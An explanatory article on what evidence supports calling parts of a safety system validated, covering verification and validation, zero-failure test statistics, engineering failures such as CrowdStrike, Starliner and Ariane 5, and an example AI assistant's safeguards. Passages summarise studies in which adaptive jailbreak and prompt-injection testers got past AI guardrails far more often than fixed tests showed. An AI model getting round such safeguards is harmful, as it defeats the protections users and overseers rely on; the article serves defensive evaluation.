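# Standards of evidence for claims about which parts of a safety or security system have been validated

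## What does it mean to say that part of a safety system has been validated?

In engineering, validation means confirming with evidence that a product serves its intended use. A safety or security system usually has many parts, which are seldom at the same stage of development. Engineers may have tested some thoroughly, built others without trying them inside the complete system, and described the rest only in a design document. The statement that the system "has been validated" may therefore be true of only some parts. Security engineers, who plan for deliberate attack, and safety engineers, who plan mostly for accidents, have long argued over what evidence such statements need. Developers of AI systems now face the same question about the safeguards around their models.

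### The basic terms

The international standard on system life cycles defines a system as a "combination of interacting elements organized to achieve one or more stated purposes". *System (glossary)*, in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, gives that definition alongside one from the profession's own society, under which a system's parts together show behaviour that the single parts do not. The second definition explains much of the difficulty of validating part of a system, because if the whole behaves in ways the parts do not, tests of the parts cannot establish how the whole will behave.

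A component is a part of a system with its own function and boundary, such as a classifier, a permission check or a halt switch. What counts as a component depends on how finely the system is divided. The standards bodies ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017) define a component relative to "a particular level of analysis" in their shared vocabulary for software and systems engineering, and note that engineers often use "module", "component" and "unit" interchangeably. A safeguard, which security standards call a control, is a component or procedure meant to prevent, limit or detect harm.

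Everyday usage mixes up verification and validation, but the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines them separately in its online vocabulary, Electropedia. Electropedia's *verification* (2024) defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Electropedia's *validation* (2024) defines validation as the same kind of confirmation, but for the requirements of "a specific intended use or application". Verification therefore gives confidence that the builders built the system correctly, while validation gives confidence that it is the right system for its intended use.

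The two can come apart badly. In the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report of the US National Academies on what justifies relying on software, one example is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy wind in September 1993. The aircraft's software kept reverse thrust, which slows a plane on the runway, switched off unless the landing gear on both sides was under compression. The plane aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software had met its specification flawlessly. What the pilots needed, however, was for reverse thrust to be off only in the air, and the specification rested on the assumption that an aircraft with uncompressed gear is always flying. Verification would have passed this software, and validation against the real need should have failed it. (The official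 investigators blamed the crew for not aborting the landing, though their recommendations also noted the software's deficiencies.)

IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems, blurs even this distinction. It defines validation in nearly the same words as Electropedia, but a note then explains it as showing that the system meets its safety requirements specification, which is itself a document. The book chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* contains the complaint that this leaves engineers without a word for software that fulfils its specification but acts inappropriately in circumstances the specification does not cover. A reader who sees only the word "validated" cannot know whether someone compared the system with the need or with a description of the need.

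Certification schemes use "validated" differently again. NIST, the US standards agency, helps run a programme for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. A module is "validated" once an accredited independent laboratory has tested it and the programme has checked the results and issued a certificate. A vendor that merely believes its product meets the standard may only call it "compliant". *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2019), the standard for bodies that check other organisations' claims, defines validation as confirming that a claim is plausible for an intended future use, so an assessor could validate a claim about a safeguard that nobody has built yet. It defines verification as confirming that a claim is truthful.

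### Three statuses and an example

Because "validated" can mean so many things, it is clearer to give each component one of three statuses. A component is *tested* when someone has measured its performance under stated conditions against a stated threshold. It is *built but not evaluated end to end* when it exists, and may have passed tests of its own, but nobody has measured its effect in the complete system. An end-to-end evaluation tests the complete system, as configured for use, from the input to the effect in the real world. A component is *specified only* when engineers have described or designed it but not built it. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2023) define a design as a specification complete enough for someone to build from, so a design can be finished before the component exists.

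The middle status covers both built components that are *connected* and ones that are not. A component is connected if the running system calls it on the path it is supposed to protect. However good its code, a component can't protect that path until it is connected, and even then it may not do so well enough.

A hypothetical AI service can illustrate all of these. Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions and can also act through software tools, for instance by sending email or changing files. The company lists four safeguards:

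- A request classifier reads each incoming request and flags dangerous ones. Testers gave it 3,000 dangerous requests and it missed none, a result that is still compatible with a true miss rate of about one in a thousand.
- A tool-permission check looks up whether the user has allowed a tool before the assistant uses it. The running service calls the check every time, but the programmers have tested it only alone, with made-up calls.
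- A halt switch is supposed to stop everything the assistant is doing. The code exists. Nothing in the running service calls it.
- An externally checkable log would let outsiders detect whether anyone had altered the record of the assistant's actions. So far it is a design document.

The classifier has been tested. The permission check and the halt switch have been built, but only the permission check is connected, and neither has been evaluated end to end. The log exists only as a specification.

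These labels depend on the claim being made. The claim that the classifier flags dangerous requests is about the classifier's own output, so a test of the classifier alone can check it. The claim that the classifier keeps dangerous requests from being answered also depends on what the rest of the service does with a flag. For that claim, the classifier is built but not evaluated end to end until someone sends requests through the whole service and looks at what comes out. For the permission check, the claim that matters to users is that the assistant does not act without permission by any route, which is also a claim about the whole service.

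### What a complete claim contains

*Software for Dependable Systems* makes the most thorough argument for spelling such things out. It asks for "the three Es": explicit claims, evidence and expertise. Its reason for wanting explicit claims is partly economic. Nobody can make every property of a complex system highly dependable at reasonable cost, so a sensible designer puts most of the effort into the properties that matter most, and the others will deserve less confidence. In the report's example of a rail signal, a wrong "stop" might be tolerable once every 10,000 hours, because it only causes delay, whereas a wrong "go" might be tolerable only once every 100 million hours. Calling the signal "dependable" without saying which error is meant would not tell a train driver how far to trust a "go".

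A claim that part of a system has been validated depends on the assumed operating conditions as well as the property tested. The National Research Council committee described a protection system in an industrial plant that must fail no more than once in a thousand demands, on the assumption that the plant will call on it at most ten times a year. At those rates, the expected interval between failures is about a century. If the plant actually calls on it 200 times a year, the interval shrinks to five years, even though the system and its measured failure rate per demand haven't changed. In such a case, the committee advised taking the system out of service, or protecting it in some other way, until someone had re-examined the argument for it or gathered more evidence.

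A physical product behaves more or less continuously, so engineers can test it at a few points and infer what happens in between, but a program may handle two inputs correctly and fail on one that lies between them. A developer's good working methods cannot replace evidence about the product either, since even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. The committee therefore refused to regard a system of unknown dependability as dependable. It wanted developers to set out their evidence in a structured argument that independent people could check, ideally for a tenth or less of what the argument cost to construct.

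ISO/IEC/IEEE similarly define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a precisely defined property. It includes limits on the property's values and on the uncertainty about them, and it holds for a certain time under stated conditions. They add that claims usually relate to particular versions of a product. Together, these requirements mean that a complete claim should name the component and its version, the property, the conditions, the evidence, and who produced the evidence and when.

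For the classifier in the example, such a claim might read, "Version 2.1 of the request classifier misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests (at 95% confidence), provided that the requests are single messages in English of the kinds in the test set. It missed none of 3,000 such requests in a test that the company's own safety team ran in March 2026." This is specific enough for a critic to ask about other languages or longer conversations, or about whether the safety team had reason to go easy on its colleagues' work.

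The version matters because, in the committee's view, a modified system is a new system, since a local change can alter how untouched parts behave, sometimes merely through recompiling them. The date also matters, because software can lose a property without being modified. For example, a program that experts considered secure may no longer be secure once someone discovers a new class of vulnerability. In the NIST programme, "validated" and "compliant" differ only in who produced the evidence.

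### The trouble with "our four-layer safety system has been validated"

Suppose the company now announces that its "four-layer safety system has been validated". Its staff could cite some work on each layer. Testers measured the classifier, and programmers tested the permission check. Colleagues may have reviewed the halt switch's code and the log's design, and under IEC 61508, design reviews count as verification.

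A customer would still naturally conclude that four layers are in operation and that someone has tested them together, when only two are in operation and nobody has tested any of them together. A customer from a government agency, used to the NIST sense of the word, might also assume that an outside laboratory was involved.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose the customer assumes that each layer independently stops nine out of ten dangerous events. Four layers would then let through one event in 10,000, while two would let through one in 100, a hundred times as many. This estimate is crude, and the layers probably aren't fully independent. It is also wrong about the log, which would record events without stopping them. But the term "four-layer" encourages this kind of estimate, and the announcement includes nothing that would correct it.

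Even separate tests of all four layers would not fully support the announcement. The National Research Council committee insisted that engineers cannot determine dependability module by module. A system can be faulty even when its components are correct, and it can achieve some of its properties despite serious flaws in its components.

### Why the statuses are not one ladder

A component marked "tested" is not necessarily better understood or more protective than one marked "specified only", and the same applies to comparisons involving the statuses in between.

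Before anyone writes code for the log, a mathematician might prove from its design that an outsider who checks the record will detect any later change to an entry. This counts as verification under IEC 61508, which applies the term to every phase of development, including design, and accepts mathematical reasoning as well as tests. For that one property, the proof would cover every possible alteration, whereas the classifier's test covered 3,000 requests. In a sense, the component at the bottom of the supposed ladder would have the strongest evidence of the four, yet it would protect nobody because it would not yet exist. Once built, the log would need further evidence that the code matches the design, as well as evidence about its environment, such as whether any outsider ever checks the record. The committee thought that arguments about the environment can rarely be fully formal, because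 they rest on assumptions that people with knowledge of the field have to confirm.

The halt switch is the opposite case. The company could try it 10,000 times in a laboratory copy of the service and find that it stops every task within a second. The switch would then count as tested for the claim "this switch stops tasks in the laboratory copy", with more trials than the classifier has had. But it would still stop nothing in the service that customers use. The permission check probably protects those customers more today, although there is much less evidence for it.

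Three questions are therefore separate: whether a component exists, whether the running system calls it, and how good the evidence is for a given property. Connecting the halt switch, for example, might take an afternoon and could make a useless safeguard useful without adding any evidence about how well it works in the real service. Because components interact, connecting it might also disrupt something that worked before.

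## What must be shown before a component is called tested?

The definition of "tested" allows many bad tests. A company could report that "the request classifier missed none of 3,000 dangerous requests" after either a careless test or a careful one, and a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell which test the company ran.

### What the test has to contain

Testers need a property they can count, such as whether the classifier flags a given dangerous request. "The classifier copes well with dangerous requests" is too vague to count. One count is rarely enough. Testers must also measure how many harmless requests the classifier flags, because a classifier that flagged every request would miss no dangerous ones but would be useless. Where danger is rare, the share of harmless requests flagged must be very low. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and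 colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. With a hundred harmless events for every attack, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every 99 real detections.

The threshold must be set before the test. A team that sees its results first can nearly always find a threshold those results meet, or a reason to drop the language in which the classifier did worst. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, proposes a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse, and in the first step developers state what requirements the safeguards should meet. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a stricter rule as part of a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. A claim about a failure rate counts as supported only if someone fixed the highest tolerable rate in advance and the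 upper end of the measured range is at or below it. Any other result leaves the claim "unresolved", which does not count as safe. Srivastava notes that the method is only a specification. The threshold should be based on how much harm is tolerable. If the service receives 50,000 dangerous requests a year, a miss rate of one in 1,000 lets about 50 of them through unflagged.

The sample must resemble the conditions of use, and a mismatch can go unnoticed. Arp and colleagues trained two existing detectors of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from the Google Play store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets, a mixture that researchers could easily assemble by accident. They then repeated the experiment with both kinds taken from Google Play. The share of malicious apps that the better detector caught fell from 96% to 85%, while its overall accuracy hardly moved (99.4% to 98.0%). The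 detector had partly learned to tell the app stores apart, since one of the five features it relied on most to recognise a harmless app was the web address of Google Play.

Without a baseline run with the safeguard off, evaluators can credit the safeguard with effects that something else caused. Many AI services put a guardrail, a filter for harmful requests, in front of a language model that is already trained to refuse many of them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two kinds of refusal by counting how often the guardrail's own fixed message appeared. With the same guardrail, models and set of harmful requests, the guardrail produced none of the refusals in one setting, 41–45% in a second and 99% in a third. Only the information given to the guardrail had changed, and the 99% depended on the evaluators giving it information that no guardrail in real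 use would have. In another comparison, two protected systems refused 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests and so looked about equally safe, but the guardrail produced 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system like the second may still be safe because the model itself refuses harmful requests, but its 91 refusals are not grounds for calling its guardrail tested.

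The baseline failure rate also needs to be high enough for a reduction to show. One of the models in that study gave harmful answers to only 3–6% of the requests with no guardrail, so no guardrail could have shown much effect on it. On another model, which gave harmful answers to 60%, a guardrail that could read the requests cut the rate to 2%, and two that could not read them left it at 59% and 61%.

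Small samples can exaggerate such differences. In Srivastava's made-up example, harm follows 12 of 40 failures with a safeguard off and 1 of 80 with it on, which looks like a 24-fold improvement. Srivastava instead divides the highest plausible rate with the safeguard on by the lowest plausible rate with it off. This calculation supports only the claim that the safeguard cuts the rate of harm to at most 41% of what it would be without it.

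Finally, testers should check that their test would detect a failure. They could switch the classifier off, rerun the 3,000 requests and see whether the test reports 3,000 misses. Where the safeguard is a human reviewer, Srivastava wants someone to plant errors among the reviewer's normal work, at the normal workload, and count how many the reviewer catches. Zhang and colleagues used harmless inputs for a similar check. In one setting, two guardrails blocked none of 100 harmful requests and none of 200 harmless ones. They were returning the same verdict on everything because they never received input they could read, so the missed harmful requests were not evidence that they were inaccurate.

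### What a clean run shows

Suppose the test of the classifier was sound in all these respects and the classifier missed none of the 3,000 requests. Its true miss rate, *p*, could still be above zero, and we need to know how high it could be. The classifier handles one dangerous request correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and it handles all of *n* independent dangerous requests correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

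If *p* were one in 100, the chance of 3,000 correct results in a row would be less than one in a trillion, so the testers can rule that rate out. If *p* were one in 10,000, the chance would be 74%, and they obviously can't. To draw a line somewhere in between, they choose a confidence level *c*, usually 95%, and rule out every rate at which a clean run would have had a probability below 1 − *c*. The highest rate that they cannot rule out satisfies

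(1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *c*.

Taking the *n*-th root of both sides gives 1 − *p* = (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*), and therefore

*p* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*).

At 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound on the failure rate is just under 0.10 for 29 clean trials, just under 0.01 for 299 and just under 0.001 for 2,995. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many trials. A good quick approximation is 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The classifier's 3,000 requests give a bound of 0.000998, which barely supports the claim that it misses fewer than one in 1,000.

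The 95% describes the method. A classifier with a true miss rate of one in 1,000 or worse would get through 2,995 trials without a miss at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular classifier is good enough also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so the trials alone don't establish that it is 95%.

Even a good component can fail this test. A classifier that misses only one request in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the claim allows, would still miss at least one of 2,995 about a quarter of the time. A single miss in 3,000 raises the upper bound to about 0.0016, which is too high to support the claim. Testers who expect this can plan a longer run from the start, since about 4,750 trials with at most one miss would support the same claim.

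All these figures assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use. If the 3,000 requests are really 100 basic requests in 30 wordings each, a classifier that recognises one wording will tend to recognise the other 29, and the evidence may be worth little more than 100 independent trials. The bound for 100 clean trials is about 3%, thirty times weaker than the bound for 3,000. A clean run on single messages in English gives no bound for long conversations, for messages in Swahili, or for failures that appear only when engineers join the classifier to other parts.

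Testers also cannot freely reuse their requests. If an earlier version missed four of the 3,000 and the developers repaired it, a clean second run on the same requests mostly shows that they repaired those four. If a program judges whether each result was a failure, and it overlooks half of the failures, a clean run is compatible with a failure rate twice as high as if the program caught them all.

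### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

One miss in 1,000 is a modest target by the standards of safety engineering. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software in systems such as aircraft controls, which usually had to have a failure probability between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for a mission of one to ten hours. One failure in a billion ten-hour missions means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures, so a single copy of the system would run for more than a million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

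Butler and Finelli found that reliability growth modelling would still require far too much testing. In this technique, developers plot how the failure rate falls as they repair faults, then extend the line to predict the effect of further repairs. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The figures for the other five programs were similarly impractical.

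Butler and Finelli's argument is weaker for systems that act rarely. If a system handles one input a month and a tester can run one every tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the same requirement drops to 16 days. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, but some safeguards do resemble it. The industrial protection system described earlier had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, and engineers with a realistic test rig could plausibly run 2,995 demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore worried that developers who merely follow a standard would miss chances to reduce risk where they could have quantified reliability. *Software Reliability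 and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the most demanding safety level, while another part recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

Combining several moderately reliable components is also not enough to show that a system is highly reliable, because the components may fail together. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, and the system goes with the majority. Each version fails on one input in a million, and the system handles one input a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions fail independently, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in a given hour. Without independence, the chance could be as high as about one in 100. Testing cannot settle which figure is right, because joint failures at a rate of one in 10 million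 hours would make the lower figure far too low but would probably not show up in a century of testing. Independence can be tested where failures are common enough to observe. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

The customer who multiplied the success rates of four safety layers made the same assumption. Srivastava advises assuming nothing about independence until someone has demonstrated it. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both could fail together anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time, while multiplying the two rates gives 2%.

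Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what an assessor may reasonably believe after a test with no failures. An assessor who first considers all failure rates equally likely, and then sees *n* trials without a failure, should give only even odds that the next *n* + 1 will also be free of failures. A year without failures therefore gives about even odds of another such year. To end up confident in a failure rate of one in a billion, an assessor must have had other evidence that made them nearly that confident before the test.

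At moderate reliability levels, such prior evidence can add a lot of confidence. Suppose an assessor reviews the permission check, a short and simple program, and is 90% sure that it has no fault, with the remaining 10% on a fault that appears once in 1,000 calls. After 2,995 clean calls, the assessor can be more than 99% sure that there is no fault. If the possible fault appears only once in a billion calls, the assessor is still about 90% sure after the same test, and any further confidence has to come from the design, a proof or the record of very similar systems. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

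### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The claim about the classifier is modest enough to be checked by testing, but its weak point is the assumption that the test requests resemble those in use. Unlike bad weather, an attacker can search for the one input in a million that a program gets wrong and send it repeatedly. A miss rate of one in 1,000 is an average over the test set, and for an attacker who has found a request that works, the rate is close to 100%. The zero-failure bound is still arithmetically correct, but it doesn't cover this attacker, whose requests come from a different population than the test requests.

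Attackers also learn from each attempt, so Arp and colleagues want researchers to evaluate security systems against an adaptive attacker who looks for weaknesses in the specific system, preferably with full knowledge of how it works.

Defences for AI systems have often done much worse once testers adapted to them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes this as a repeated pattern, and the newest results fit it. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), the defences appeared to give roughly three times as much protection in fixed tests as they did against testers who had ten attempts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over several defences on one model, the attackers' highest success rate rose from 21.7% in fixed tests to 41.8%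 in adaptive ones. On a second model the rise was smaller (11.5 percentage points).

Fixed tests still have some value. In the first of these experiments, they ranked the defences in the same order as the adaptive tests did, and the best defence still helped considerably. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that stopped 94% of attempts in a fixed test and did only modestly worse when testers adapted. But a reader who has only the fixed result can't tell how much worse a defence would do against testers who adapt.

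A claim based on an adaptive test should state what the testers knew, what access they had, and how many attempts or hours they got. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations of language models go wrong, finds no basis for a general ranking of defences, because researchers have tested them under different assumptions about the attacker's access and effort. It concludes that current techniques can offer "bounded rather than absolute robustness" against strong attackers. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the AI Security Institute similarly reported after two years of testing that safeguards were getting better but that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

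### Why nobody can observe security

Even an adaptive test may find nothing only because the testers gave up too soon. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure, because the attack that breaks it may not have happened yet. A successful attack can therefore confirm a claim of insecurity, but no evidence can refute one. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not disprove the claim that such passwords are insecure.

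Herley is most troubled by the effect on lists of required safeguards. To refute "you are not secure without X", someone would have to produce a system that is secure without X, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. New information can therefore justify adding a safeguard to the list but never removing one, so useless measures accumulate. The milder claim that X "improves" security has the same defect if its supporters can explain away every study that finds no difference. Sometimes they will have a good explanation, just as passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.

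Testing safeguards against attackers is still worthwhile, because one successful attack refutes the claim that a safeguard is sufficient against that kind of attack. For claims of improvement, Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the safeguard should make an observable difference. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim is false. The conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is useless, because a defender of the claim can always reply that the attacker was not motivated enough.

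For the classifier, a refutable claim might read, "Five outside testers with full documentation and forty hours each will get no more than two dangerous requests past version 2.1." A third dangerous request getting through would prove it wrong. This seems to be a good answer to Herley's problem, but it makes the choice of attacker very important. A company could choose inexperienced testers, give them an afternoon and truthfully report that they found nothing. The stated effort should match what the service can expect from real attackers, because a claim about two hundred hours of effort doesn't support conclusions about two thousand.

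### How often published research meets these requirements

Researchers often fall short of these requirements, even in work that passed review at the best conferences. Arp and colleagues, whose study the USENIX Security Symposium published in 2022, examined 30 papers from the previous ten years at the four leading security conferences. All of them applied machine learning to a security problem, such as detecting malicious software. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten pitfalls, discussed their findings in front of a third, and gave the paper's authors the benefit of the doubt. Every paper had at least three. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, a later version of the study, give the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present:

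| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only in the laboratory and do not discuss practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The reported figures hide what matters in use, such as false alarms | 33% |
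| Spurious correlations | The system learns an accidental feature of the data | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The comparison with other methods is missing or too narrow | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the learning system itself | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | Some of the "right answers" are wrong | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data | 10% |
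| Base rate fallacy | Researchers forget how rare attacks are when they interpret results | 10% |

If papers that only partly dealt with a pitfall are included, the share with sampling bias rises to 90% and the share with data snooping to 73%. The team picked the papers as representative examples, not at random, so the percentages may not hold exactly for the whole field. The team contacted 135 authors. The 49 who replied did not dispute the general picture, and on average they reported between two and three of the pitfalls in their own work. The papers had discussed only 22% of the cases.

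*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), by a team that again included Arp, later did the same for research on language models. The team reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that they could identify at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper, but the papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases. In 65% of the papers, test data had leaked, or probably had leaked, into the model's training data. When Evertz and colleagues let a fifth of the test data into training, the score of a system for finding software vulnerabilities rose by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly half of the papers drew conclusions about untested models.

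The most common pitfall, fully present in 74% of the papers, was failing to say exactly which model the researchers had used. None of those papers mentioned the problem. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published detector of hateful posts whose description said only that it used "GPT-4", and ran it on three versions of that model. It caught 82% of the hateful posts with one version, 62% with another, and 41% with the third. A company that wrote only "GPT-4" in its test record could not say which of these three detectors it had tested.

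## What can be claimed for a component that is built but not evaluated end to end?

The test of the request classifier did not run the code that acts on its flags, and the programmers have tried the permission check only with made-up calls. Engineers have often inferred from results like these that the whole system would work, but that inference can be wrong for several reasons.

### How tested parts have failed together

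On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers running its software. The software compares activity on each computer with patterns that may indicate an attack, and CrowdStrike sends out new patterns as data files without changing the program itself. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a type of pattern introduced that February had 21 fields, but the code that fed data to the pattern-matching program supplied only 20 values. Before release, a separate validator program checked every pattern against the official definition, which listed 21 fields, so a pattern that used all 21 looked correct.

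The tests missed the mismatch because every test pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the matching program never needed the missing value. The automated tests consisted of 12 fixed cases that the developers had chosen as representative. On 5 March the new type also passed a stress test on a variety of operating systems and workloads and was, in the company's words, "validated for use". Four patterns went out in March and April and worked as expected. In July, CrowdStrike released a pattern that required a specific value in the 21st field. The matching program read past the end of its list of 20 values, and Windows crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

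CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the July patterns based on the March stress test, its trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases. These were reasonable grounds for some confidence, but none of them involved a pattern that used the 21st field. The stress test supported a claim about patterns with a wildcard in that field, but the company relied on it for all patterns of the type.

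Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, failed to reach the station on its first orbital flight because its tests had stopped too early to catch a clock error. The flight, in December 2019, carried no crew. NASA later explained that the capsule copied the time from its rocket's computer too early in the countdown, before the rocket had set the correct time, so the capsule's clock was wrong by 11 hours. After the capsule separated from the rocket, its software treated the engine burn that should have put it into orbit as long past and skipped it. Ground controllers commanded a burn, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station.

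Boeing had tested the launch jointly with the rocket's maker, but Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports that the company had divided the mission into segments and tested each one separately. The joint test ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, before the burn, which was due about half an hour after lift-off. John Mulholland, who managed the programme, said the test would have revealed the error if it had run "a number of minutes longer". A test that begins in the middle of a mission relies on an assumption about the state in which the previous segment left the spacecraft, and here that assumption was false.

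Engineers who searched the rest of the software during the flight found another error. Before re-entry, the capsule discards its service module, which then has to steer clear by itself. The module needs a different table of its thrusters and valves for this maneuver, but its propulsion controller had only the table for the joined spacecraft, so the two parts could have collided. When Boeing tested this stage, the real controller was in New Mexico for engine firings, so the engineers used a simulated substitute, called an emulator, which did not reveal the missing table. SpaceNews adds that the documents describing the controller's interfaces had omitted the requirement for a second table. An emulator can easily have the same omission. Once the real controller was back in the laboratory, the engineers reproduced the fault and sent the capsule a correction about three hours before landing.

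The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996 because a part that had worked well on Ariane 4 was used in new conditions. The part was the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, and engineers had reused it almost unchanged. One of its functions served only to align the unit before launch, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement about interrupted countdowns. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so a number related to that speed grew too large for the 16 bits the program allowed for it, and the unit shut down. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

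The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial reference unit. The unit's tests were rigorous and in some respects went beyond what Ariane 5 needed, but nobody had tested it with that trajectory. Simulations of the complete flight used software models in place of the real units. The Board saw a definite risk in treating such equipment as "validated by qualification on its own" or by its earlier service on Ariane 4. After the accident, a simulation that ran the unit's software with the real trajectory reproduced the failure.

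A component also protects nothing if the running system never gives it any work. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a system their company built to authorise and record the actions of AI agents. One verifier checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. They also found a catalogue of alerts that no program was evaluating, and a readiness check that could never give a negative result. In each case the status report was based on the absence of reported problems. On such a report, a verifier that has examined no records looks the same as one that has examined a million and found no errors. The account is short and comes from the system's own builders, but they had little reason to invent it. They now distinguish components that are "built" from those that are "wired", or connected.

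### The end-to-end argument

More careful work on each part would have prevented some of these failures, but it could not have shown that the whole worked. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives the classic explanation, using the example of copying a file from one computer to another. The file can be damaged when the first computer reads it from disk, when software copies it between areas of memory, when the network carries it, or when the second computer writes it to disk. Engineers could try to make every step more reliable. Alternatively, the second computer could read the finished copy back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number computed from the file's contents) and send the checksum to the first computer for comparison with the original's. If the two differ, the computers try again.

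This single comparison covers errors at every step, including ones nobody anticipated. A careful file transfer needs it no matter how reliable the network is, because the network can't prevent errors on the disks or in memory.

Saltzer and colleagues describe a failure at MIT. One of its networks used a checksum on data sent between gateways, which are computers that each join two local networks, so programmers assumed that the network was reliable. But data was unprotected while it was inside a gateway, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Every transfer between gateways passed its check, yet over time the fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files. Their owners had to find the damage by comparing the files with old listings by hand.

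The paper is about where designers should place functions, but its argument also applies to evidence. A claim about what happens at the far end of a system has to be checked there. Saltzer and colleagues pointed out that a network can easily confirm it delivered a message, but the sender usually wants to know whether the recipient acted on it. Similarly, a log entry showing that the halt switch received a command is not evidence that the assistant stopped. A mathematical proof that stops at an interface also doesn't show what happens beyond it.

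"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" still finds checks on the parts useful. Without them, if a network loses one message in 100, a file that takes 1,000 messages will arrive complete only about once in 23,000 attempts. Component tests are similarly useful because they find many faults early and with little effort, and they show where a fault is, which a failed end-to-end test often does not.

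### Why failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Even a company that knows each component's failure rate cannot calculate the rate for the whole system without knowing how the failures overlap. If the two safeguards with failure rates of 0.1 and 0.2 examine the same 1,000 dangerous requests, the first misses 100 and the second misses 200. A request gets through only if both miss it. If the failures are independent, the second safeguard misses a fifth of the 100 requests that the first one missed, so 20 requests get through, a joint failure rate of 0.02.

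The two rates alone do not reveal whether this is right. If all of the first safeguard's misses are among the second's, 100 requests get through, and adding the second safeguard has achieved nothing. If the safeguards never miss the same request, none get through. For any failure rates *a* and *b*, the joint rate lies between

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*),

which in this example means between 0 and 0.1. By the same reasoning, the customer who expected four layers to let through one dangerous event in 10,000 could see as many as one in ten get through.

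Some components protect people only if they all work. If a classifier fails on 10% of dangerous requests and the code that acts on its flags fails on 20%, the two together fail on between 20% and 30% (28% if the failures are independent). This range leaves out faults like CrowdStrike's, which arise between two components and may not appear in the measured failure rate of either.

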